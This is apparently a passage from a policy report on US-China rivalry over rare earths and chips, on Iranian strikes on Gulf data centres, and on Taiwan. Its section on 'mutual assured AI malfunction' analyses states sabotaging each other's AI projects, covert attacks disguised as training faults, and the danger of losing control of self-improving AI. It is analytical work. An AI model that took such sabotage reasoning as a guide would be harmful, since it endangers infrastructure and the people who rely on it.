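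Companies would not have ended the dependence on Chinese refining on their own, because the losses from a cutoff are spread over many buyers, and none wants to pay for a refinery that protects the others. Chinese producers can also lower their prices until a newcomer fails. Molycorp, an earlier owner of the Mountain Pass mine, reopened it after a rare-earth scare in 2010 and went bankrupt in 2015 when prices fell.

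In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years, so Chinese producers could no longer ruin it by selling cheaply. The market price was then about $60. At that price the government would pay $50 on every kilogram, or $50 million for each thousand tonnes. In January 2026 the government also took 10% of USA Rare Earth as part of a $1.6 billion investment, and in February Trump announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals.

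Washington has also organised its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Members promise to reduce dependence on suppliers that could coerce them and to look for joint projects, but the declaration isn't binding. It could still help countries coordinate, which price guarantees can't do, since a refinery in one country needs ore from another and customers in a third. Beijing may well see Pax Silica as an attempt to shut China out, which would give it another reason to build its own supply chain.

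Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths is slow. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships, China reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan for about two months. Japan then lent money to the Australian miner Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of these materials. It took more than a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, and the yttrium shortage of 2026 shows that Japan is still vulnerable to supply disruptions.

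### When mutual dependence restrains and when it provokes

The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argued that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends on imports has much to lose from a fight if it expects to keep getting them, but if it expects a cutoff, its dependence gives it a reason to act before it grows weaker.

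The events of 2025 fit the peaceful half of the theory. Each government found that the other could stop something important within weeks, and each soon gave way. American companies' profits in China also encourage restraint. In a 2026 US-China Business Council survey cited by China's commerce ministry, 92% of the companies reported profitable operations there. The ministry has an interest in publicising that number, but the companies also lobby Washington for calm.

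However, the two countries' threats take effect at different speeds. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new chips falls behind over years. China therefore has the advantage in a short confrontation and the United States in a long one. This may tempt China to hit hard early, before US allies can adjust, and the United States to endure the damage and keep its controls.

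A complete chip embargo also restrains Beijing less than a partial one. As long as China can buy some Nvidia chips or rent them in Malaysia, Washington can threaten to cut off that access. Once Washington has closed every route, it can no longer make that threat, and Beijing has less reason to keep exporting minerals. This is an argument for letting China have some chips, though Nvidia clearly stands to gain from it and the chips would also strengthen Chinese AI. Even after a complete embargo, Washington could still withhold other things, such as aircraft parts, design software and access to American consumers.

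Both countries' leverage is also likely to shrink. American mines and magnet factories should produce much more by about 2028, and Huawei may produce far more chips by 2030. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, even though doing so pushes the other side to find alternatives faster. So far China has mostly used its minerals to bargain. Since Busan it has retaliated mainly against arms makers, drone companies and minor service firms, and it has not restored the October 2025 controls that could disrupt chipmaking worldwide. Washington has still added new controls despite this restraint.

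## Attacks on data centres and the case for preventive sabotage

In March 2026, at the start of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in drone attacks. A year earlier, "Superintelligence Strategy" had argued that great powers would threaten such attacks for a different purpose, to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate them.

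### The strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power supplies. A customer who runs copies of a program in two zones should stay online if one fails. The UAE region has three zones.

On 1 March, the day after the war began, AWS (2026) reported in its status log that "objects" had struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the power. According to the log, the strike happened at about 4:30 p.m. in the UAE (4:30 a.m. Pacific time), although The Next Web (2026) dates it to before dawn. A second zone lost power about 17 hours later. On 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that a nearby strike had damaged one of its Bahrain sites. Water from firefighting added to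 the damage.

AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service worked normally until a second zone failed. This redundancy protects very well against accidents. If each of three zones is out of action 0.1% of the time, and the failures are independent, at least two will be out together for about 95 seconds a year. That estimate doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit two zones in two days.

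The strikes disrupted banks, ride-hailing services and payment companies across the Gulf, according to The Next Web. AWS waived its March fees and urged customers to move to other regions. On 30 April it said repairs in the UAE would take several months, and on 15 September it announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in one of the UAE zones. The losses were worse in Bahrain, where AWS said it could not restore anything "hosted exclusively in this Region", according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). The damage there spanned several zones and was more than even AWS's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

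AWS said in a statement that most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The permanent losses therefore fell on customers without a copy in another region. Some may have had little choice, because data-residency laws can require companies to keep certain records inside the country. AWS is replacing the equipment but has not said when the regions will reopen.

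Data centres had come under physical attack before. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its invasion. Ukraine kept its services running by moving data to commercial clouds in other European countries, much as Amazon's customers later did.

### Confirmed strikes and Iranian claims

On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the lack of service could not confirm the strike.

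*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article of 4 August republished by Egypt Independent, treats the July strike as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage, but those images could show damage from the spring. AWS reported one damaged site in Bahrain in March and damage across several zones in September. The change suggests that Iran hit Bahrain more than once, but it does not show that any of the damage dates from July.

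| Event in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1–2 March: drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed it |
| 2 April: Iran strikes an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iranian claim |
| 21 July: Iran destroys an AWS site in Bahrain with cruise missiles | Iranian claim, which CNN repeats as fact |
| By early August: the United States attacks an Iranian data centre | CNN report |

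### Why Iran chose data centres

The IRGC said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American armed forces. It also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir sites. In July it said the strike it claimed was a response to Amazon's cloud work for American military intelligence and retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

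Economic damage was probably at least as important. Iran could not match American air power, so it attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist sites in countries that host American forces. AI data centres suit this strategy because they are expensive, hard to protect and important to the Gulf states' plans for their economies after oil. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first 200 megawatts of one such project will cost $7.6 billion, or about $38,000 per kilowatt. Analysts usually put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Even if air defences shot down 19 of every 20 drones, each hit would cost Iran at most about $1 million, roughly the cost of building capacity for two eight-chip servers.

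The evidence of military use is weaker than Iran suggests. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) notes that Claude, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran, runs on Amazon's cloud. It concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. But Amazon's cloud has data centres on several continents, and Amazon keeps American classified work in separate regions. Nobody has published evidence that the damaged buildings in the UAE or Bahrain were used for any of this work.

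The article is more persuasive about the politics. The United States approved chip exports to G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and to Saudi Arabia's Humain on condition that they phase out Huawei's equipment. G42 then became one of only two non-American firms on the IRGC's target list. The condition was meant to keep chips away from China, but it had made it easier for Iran to treat the buyers as part of the American side.

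### When a data centre is a lawful target

The usual legal test comes from Article 52 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most governments accept this definition as binding on all states.

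A data centre that an army uses to choose targets would meet the test, even if banks use it too. The owner's work for an army somewhere else is not enough to make a data centre meet the test. Iran would therefore need evidence about the particular buildings, not just about Amazon's contracts. If an attacker is in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, the protocol requires it to presume that the place is civilian.

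An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law is unsettled on how to count harm to data. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an "object", so its loss does not in itself count as damage to civilian property. On this view, if a hospital lost its records and a patient died as a result, only the death would count. The International Committee of the Red Cross has objected that digital files should not have less protection than paper ones.

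The United States interprets the law more broadly than most countries. The Pentagon's manual also allows attacks on economic assets that help an enemy sustain its war, and American officials used this argument to justify bombing the Islamic State's oil business. Iran could make the same argument, but it would still have to show how cloud services for Gulf banks sustained the American war effort. Making the war expensive for the UAE, in the hope that it would press Washington to stop, would give Iran a political advantage rather than a military one.

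In peacetime, the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Most lawyers reject a right to attack a project that might become dangerous years later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. A missile strike on a rival's AI project would face the same objection.

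### Gulf AI plans after the strikes

The largest target Iran has threatened is still under construction. In May 2025 Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

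In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site, which was near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters later confirmed the location with two people familiar with the project. Iran made its threat conditional on American attacks on Iranian power plants and other energy sites, according to DataCentreNews UK.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

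Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy, but each site would need its own air defence, and sites far apart are better suited to answering users' questions than to training a single model.

The war has not stopped the first phase. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and that testing is under way. Epoch AI expects them to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, about a quarter of what all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025. It expects the campus to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war, so the forecast may not reflect any changes to the plan.

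OpenAI's part is less certain. Officials had said it would be the first tenant and would eventually take 20% of the campus, or one gigawatt. By mid-September it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The war may be the reason, but so may price or other terms. OpenAI has not abandoned Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes a series of agreements the company signed there, while Gulf funds reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20–30 billion.

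*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and failed. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reports that the Gulf's richest states are still planning a massive build-out. Governments with oil money can accept the risk for reasons of national strategy, but private investors have more reason to hesitate, and foreign tenants can rent elsewhere, such as in Texas. Insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, when owners can get it at all, and some insurers' clients are reconsidering their projects.

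### Helium from Qatar

The war also threatened the supply of helium, which chip factories use to carry heat away from wafers. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, and usually exports it through the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was still attacking ships in November. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so buyers can't build up large stocks in ordinary shipping containers. In 2017 Qatar had to shut its helium plants for several weeks when its neighbours closed their borders to it.

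Any helium shortage in 2026 did not stop the main chipmakers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were still full in October, and memory shipments had not fallen. Chipmakers may have paid more for helium, but a company that sells every wafer at a high price can outbid most other buyers.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

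Their argument begins with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the state in charge would get a decade of AI development in a year. That state might be able to disarm its rivals if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they would rather disable the project than wait. They conclude that no state makes the attempt, because each can foresee that its rivals would respond this way.

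Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also use it to oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed.

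For the threat to work, four conditions have to hold:

- **Detection.** Rivals must learn about a dangerous project in time.
- **A recognised threshold.** Each side must know which projects would lead the other to attack.
- **Effective attacks.** Sabotage must stop the project or delay it for long enough to matter.
- **Controlled escalation.** The attack must not lead to a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

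A simple calculation shows how demanding the first three conditions are. Suppose a project costs K and would win a prize worth V. A rival detects it in time with probability d, decides to act with probability w, and stops it with probability q. A state that cares only about the expected gain will go ahead if

(1 − dwq) × V > K

If the prize is worth ten times the cost, the rival has to stop the project more than 90% of the time to deter the state, so d, w and q must average about 97%. If each is 90%, the rival stops the project only 73% of the time, and the state goes ahead.

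The rival can improve these odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The rival can also threaten to damage something else the state values, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. In the example with 90% probabilities, a penalty of just over twice the project's cost would be enough to deter the state, if the rival imposed it whenever it decided to act. But deterrence would then depend less on sabotaging AI than on the ordinary threats great powers already make.

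### Detecting a project and agreeing on a threshold

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI tracks their construction from commercial satellite images, and Iran located Stargate UAE before its site was public. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are used for. A state would need spies, hacked communications or inspections to learn whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research.

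Hendrycks and colleagues propose having AI systems inspect a project's code and report only whether the project obeys the agreed limits, so that no human inspector sees its secrets. They also want to track advanced chips, mainly to stop them from being smuggled to terrorists and rogue states. But if chips reported their location, a potential attacker would also learn where to strike, which gives governments another reason to refuse such chips.

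The threshold for sabotage is even harder to define. The paper distinguishes fully autonomous AI research from the current kind, in which AI assists people. But a company can hand over more of the work to AI every month without any single step that looks like the start of full autonomy. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that MAIM needs clearer and earlier thresholds. A state that waits for proof of a recursion may act too late. If research runs ten times faster than normal and the state takes three months to confirm the evidence and choose a response, the project will make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time.

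The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised related doubts the same year about whether states could see enough of each other's projects, whether they could react fast enough and whether an attack would be decisive. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". They argued that deterrence can work without an exact threshold and that critics should compare it with the alternatives, which also have serious problems.

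Nuclear powers have kept the peace with vague threats, but they were vague mainly about smaller provocations, and they could all recognise a nuclear attack when it happened. It is hard to recognise when a state has crossed the threshold in AI. A state could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, and its rival might never find the right moment to act.

### Whether sabotage would stop an AI project

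The Gulf strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that burying them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get into a buried site, and a rival could sabotage it before it opened.

Permanently stopping a project is harder than damaging its facilities. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret and much larger weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had strengthened Saddam Hussein's determination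 to get a bomb.

AI projects may recover from attacks more easily than nuclear ones, because a developer can copy a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To eliminate a finished model, an attacker would have to destroy every copy, including any in other countries. Destroying the chips can still interrupt training and limit how many copies of the model can run, so an attacker has more to gain before training ends than afterwards.

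The chip shortage would also make the same attack much worse for China than for the United States. Suppose an attacker destroyed a site with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, the number Epoch AI expects in the first two Stargate UAE buildings. Replacing that computing power would take about four days of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, but more than three months of Huawei's. American companies also have far more large sites to fall back on. The two sides would therefore not be equally vulnerable, although the word "mutual" suggests they would be. Export controls make this imbalance worse because they slow China's efforts to replace what it loses.

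This imbalance could make China more cautious about starting an exchange of attacks. But it could also make China less willing to wait, because the United States is more likely to reach a recursion first and would be harder to stop once it had spread the work over many sites.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. To limit the danger, they want states to explain the ladder to one another in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also recommend agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and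 the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American research organisation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger appears.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
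|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Evidence of the act | Missiles in flight or explosions | Intelligence about work inside a data centre |
| Effect of the response | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays the project, perhaps briefly |

This difference makes MAIM less stable. A state deterred by nuclear weapons can stay safe by doing nothing, but under MAIM both states have to keep judging whether the other has gone too far. A mistaken judgement can lead to an attack on a country that was doing nothing unusual.

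There is also little precedent for preventive attacks on a nuclear-armed state. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, even though China had no bomb until 1964. Today the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres would be hard to believe unless the danger seemed extreme.

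Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it's a poor way to send a warning. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives saboteurs cover. A government won't be deterred if it thinks the sabotage was a software fault. It may also blame a real fault on a rival that did nothing, and retaliate. Announcing the attack would clear up the confusion, but the saboteur would lose the cover that keeps the risk of war low.

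Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections, because a government that can show its project is harmless has less to fear. But governments would have to trust the inspections enough to risk what they might reveal.

### How far the Gulf strikes test the theory

Iran showed that a state with a much weaker air force can use cheap weapons to put data centres out of action for months. But its attacks provide little evidence about deterrence. The damaged buildings were commercial cloud sites, not laboratories close to a breakthrough, and Iran did not demand that anyone stop developing AI. It was already at war with the United States, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting one. The UAE and Bahrain also have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

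Iran's threat against Stargate UAE fits the theory more closely because it named an AI project. Construction continued, but this was not a failure of MAIM, because Iran wanted to protect its power plants, not limit the UAE's AI.

The UAE's response is more troubling for the theory. After the strikes, its officials considered dispersing data centres, burying them and surrounding them with interceptors. These precautions make sense for a country under attack, but MAIM is stable only if the most powerful AI projects remain vulnerable. American and Chinese planners have watched the same war and have the same reason to protect their own sites. If they do, each may wonder what the other is preparing to defend, and stopping a rival's project would require a larger attack.

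## Taiwan and whether states go to war over chips

A state trying to hold back American AI for years would do more damage by attacking chip factories than by attacking data centres. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people off the coast of China. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A war there would stop production of the chips that the United States is trying to keep from China, and analysts disagree about whether this makes war more or less likely.

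### The cost of losing Taiwan's chips

In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated what several kinds of crisis would cost in their first year.

| Loss of output in the first year | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% (assumed) |
| Blockade that lasts a year | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | no estimate |

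In the model, a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, more than the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid pandemic. This estimate combines the effects of missing chips, lost trade and falling markets. Based on the model's figures for 2024, the world would lose 62% of its supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of simpler ones without Taiwan. The economists assume that industries that need chips would cut their output by about the same share, because a product missing one chip is usually worthless. In the model's war scenario, China would also stop exporting its own simpler chips, trade between the United States and China would end, and American allies would put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods.

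Some of these assumptions may make the estimate too high. The modelled war lasts a year, although the economists think a few months more plausible, and companies could use stockpiles for part of that time. Countries at war also sometimes keep trading with each other. Ukraine did not formally restrict its trade with Russia in the chaos at the start of the 2022 invasion, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*. But the estimate may also be too low, because the model leaves out a cutoff of Chinese minerals and may understate a stock-market crash now that share prices depend so much on AI. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15%.

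The blockade estimate of about $5.9 trillion is the better guide to what the chips themselves are worth, because the chip shortage causes most of that loss.

AI would be harmed more slowly than other industries. Smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%, but data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The world's AI computing power, which has been increasing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, would nearly stop growing.

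### Invasion, blockade and sabotage

A Chinese invasion would probably begin with missile strikes on Taiwan and perhaps on nearby American bases. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so even accurate missiles might damage chip factories. Bloomberg Economics considers an invasion unlikely for now. A failed invasion would be a disaster for the Chinese Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification.

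A blockade could start with an apparently administrative measure, such as a rule that all cargo for Taiwan must pass a Chinese customs inspection. China's coast guard would stop the ships, with the navy close behind. Taiwan's chip factories would survive, but they would run short of chemicals and perhaps of electricity, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and usually stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. Stocks of chips in other countries would run out within weeks. A blockade is a more flexible threat than an invasion because China could offer to lift it in return for concessions. But it would not give China control of the island, and the United States might try to break it.

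Saboteurs could stop production without an open attack, for example with malware or by damaging the power supply. In August 2018, TSMC accidentally let in a computer virus while installing software for a new machine, and it took about three days to get all its factories working again. A deliberate attack could do much more damage. It might slow American AI development for a while, as in the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it would not advance China's claim to Taiwan.

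### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. The idea is that Taiwan's chips protect it because China buys them and would lose them in a war, and because the United States needs them enough to fight for them.

Some evidence suggests that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips restrains it. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles over the island and blocked some of its farm exports but did not restrict the chip trade. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, points out that China then relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips.

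American export controls have weakened this restraint. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China loses less from a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their best chips anyway, while the United States still depends on them. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a lead in AI that China could never close, they might see an attack as a way to take Taiwan and slow American AI at the same time. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict such an attack, and they stress that politics will matter most to Beijing and that China's leaders may not believe human-level AI is close.

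The shield also depends on what the United States would do. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares Taiwan's chips with the Confederacy's cotton in the American Civil War. In 1861 Southerners held back cotton because they believed Britain, whose mills needed it, would have to help them. Britain used up its stocks, bought from India and Egypt, and stayed out of the war. The comparison is imperfect, since Taiwan isn't withholding anything and nobody could replace TSMC as fast as Britain found other cotton. But it shows that a country can depend heavily on a supplier and still refuse to fight for it, as Britain did even though the Union, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

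The most convincing explanation of why China wants Taiwan is its political claim to the island, beside which chips matter little. The Communist government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and the two sides had already clashed in two crises in the strait before TSMC opened in 1987. Bloomberg Economics thinks China would be most likely to invade if it believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. Chips could still affect when China acts and whether the United States responds.

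### Why China could stop the factories but not run them

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would stop the company's factories from operating, because they need constant contact with suppliers abroad. TSMC's extreme-ultraviolet machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, which also supplies the engineers and spare parts that keep them running. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could disable the machines remotely. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking, which spoil if stored too long. Nvidia and other American designers would stop sending new designs, and many of TSMC's engineers might flee or refuse to work. The United States would probably extend its export controls to Taiwan, a step Bloomberg Economics considers possible even after a peaceful unification.

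If China captured a factory, its engineers could study the machines, recruit some of the staff, and perhaps keep older production lines going with Chinese supplies. But the most advanced lines would soon stop, and restarting them without foreign help would take years. Some American scholars have proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invades, to make the island a less attractive target. That threat would add little deterrence if the factories would stop anyway.

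Denying the chips to the United States is therefore a more plausible aim for China than seizing them, but it would not remove the lead that American companies already have. Five of them owned the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned about 1 million. If Nvidia's production stopped completely and Huawei kept producing the equivalent of 880,000 H100s a year, Chinese companies would need about 15 years to reach 14 million. Huawei might grow fast enough to shorten this to a few years, but it would have to do so during a war and without foreign memory chips. An attack would stop the American lead from growing, but most of the lead that worried Beijing would already be installed in data centres across the Pacific.

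### Copeland's theory of trade and war

Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to last, which applies directly to Taiwan. He adds that a state fearing an embargo can help cause one. If it builds a larger navy or tries to control its suppliers, its trading partners see this as aggression and restrict trade further.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values war at 40 after counting the risk of defeat. It values peace at 100 with open trade, 60 with some restrictions and 30 with a complete cutoff. The state would prefer peace under open trade or some restrictions, but war under a complete cutoff.

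Leaders rarely know which of these futures they face. If p is the chance that trade stays open and the alternative is a complete cutoff, peace is the better choice when

100p + 30(1 − p) > 40, or p > 1/7

The state should therefore keep the peace unless it is at least 86% sure of a cutoff. If its generals promise a quick victory and war seems worth 70, it will fight if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is at least 43%. The military balance can matter as much as trade. If China came to doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan, war would look better to it even if export rules stayed the same.

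### The oil embargo of 1941

Copeland's main analogy for China is Japan before Pearl Harbor. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina. Washington froze Japanese assets and oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined the embargo. Japan had enough oil for two years at most, and less if it fought a larger war. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the East Indies.

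Some historians think officials in Washington enforced the freeze more strictly than President Roosevelt intended, but Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with a historian of sanctions, compares the embargo with today's chip controls. It uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for leaders' sense that time is running out, which can push them into war.

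Copeland's critics doubt that trade explains so much. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham notes that assassinations and other pressures helped leave Japan with uncompromising leaders, who chose a war that many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have backed down. Fordham also objects to how Copeland chose his cases. Copeland studied 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991, along with the years leading up to them, and found support for his theory in 86.7% of the cases. But he left out long periods of peace, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896. If gloomy expectations about trade came before 26 wars but also before 300 periods without one (an invented figure), war would have followed them only 8% of the time.

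### Whether chip controls come close to the embargo

Without oil, Japan's warships and aircraft would eventually have stopped running. Chinese weapons need few advanced chips, and the army can get priority for the ones Huawei makes. China also still trades with most of the world, while Japan faced a cutoff of many other goods besides oil.

A rough comparison also suggests that war would cost China far more than chip controls. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips could soon be worth $50 billion a year. A war that cut China's output by 11%, as in the Bloomberg estimate, would cost it roughly $2.2 trillion in the first year, more than 40 times as much. In the illustration, chip controls might reduce the value of peace from 100 to somewhere in the 90s. They would bring it near 30 only if Chinese leaders believed that falling behind in AI meant permanent American domination,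 and no public evidence shows that they believe this.

China can also retaliate without fighting, which Japan could hardly do. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, notes that American concessions on tariffs and chip sales soon followed China's mineral controls. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, criticises this "tech détente" for giving up a long-term advantage to calm relations. But if Copeland is right, the détente also gave Beijing reason to expect that trade could improve, at least until the new limits on remote access in November.

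Events since 2022 have partly tested the theory. In August 2022, Copeland warned that China might take Taiwan if it suspected that the United States would cut off Chinese access to Taiwanese chips. Less than two months later, the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips, most of which TSMC makes. China responded over the following years with subsidies, smuggling and mineral controls, but did not invade. The test is incomplete because Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from Taiwan. Copeland also cites a prominent Chinese economist who said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. The sanctions on Russia go far beyond chip controls, and the economist does not set policy.

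### What research on oil wars suggests

Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, found no major war that a state had started simply to get oil, the resource that people most often expect states to fight over. She examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 in places that had oil or gas, or were thought to. States did clash over oil itself about 20 times, but these incidents were brief and mostly without deaths, and none grew into a larger war.

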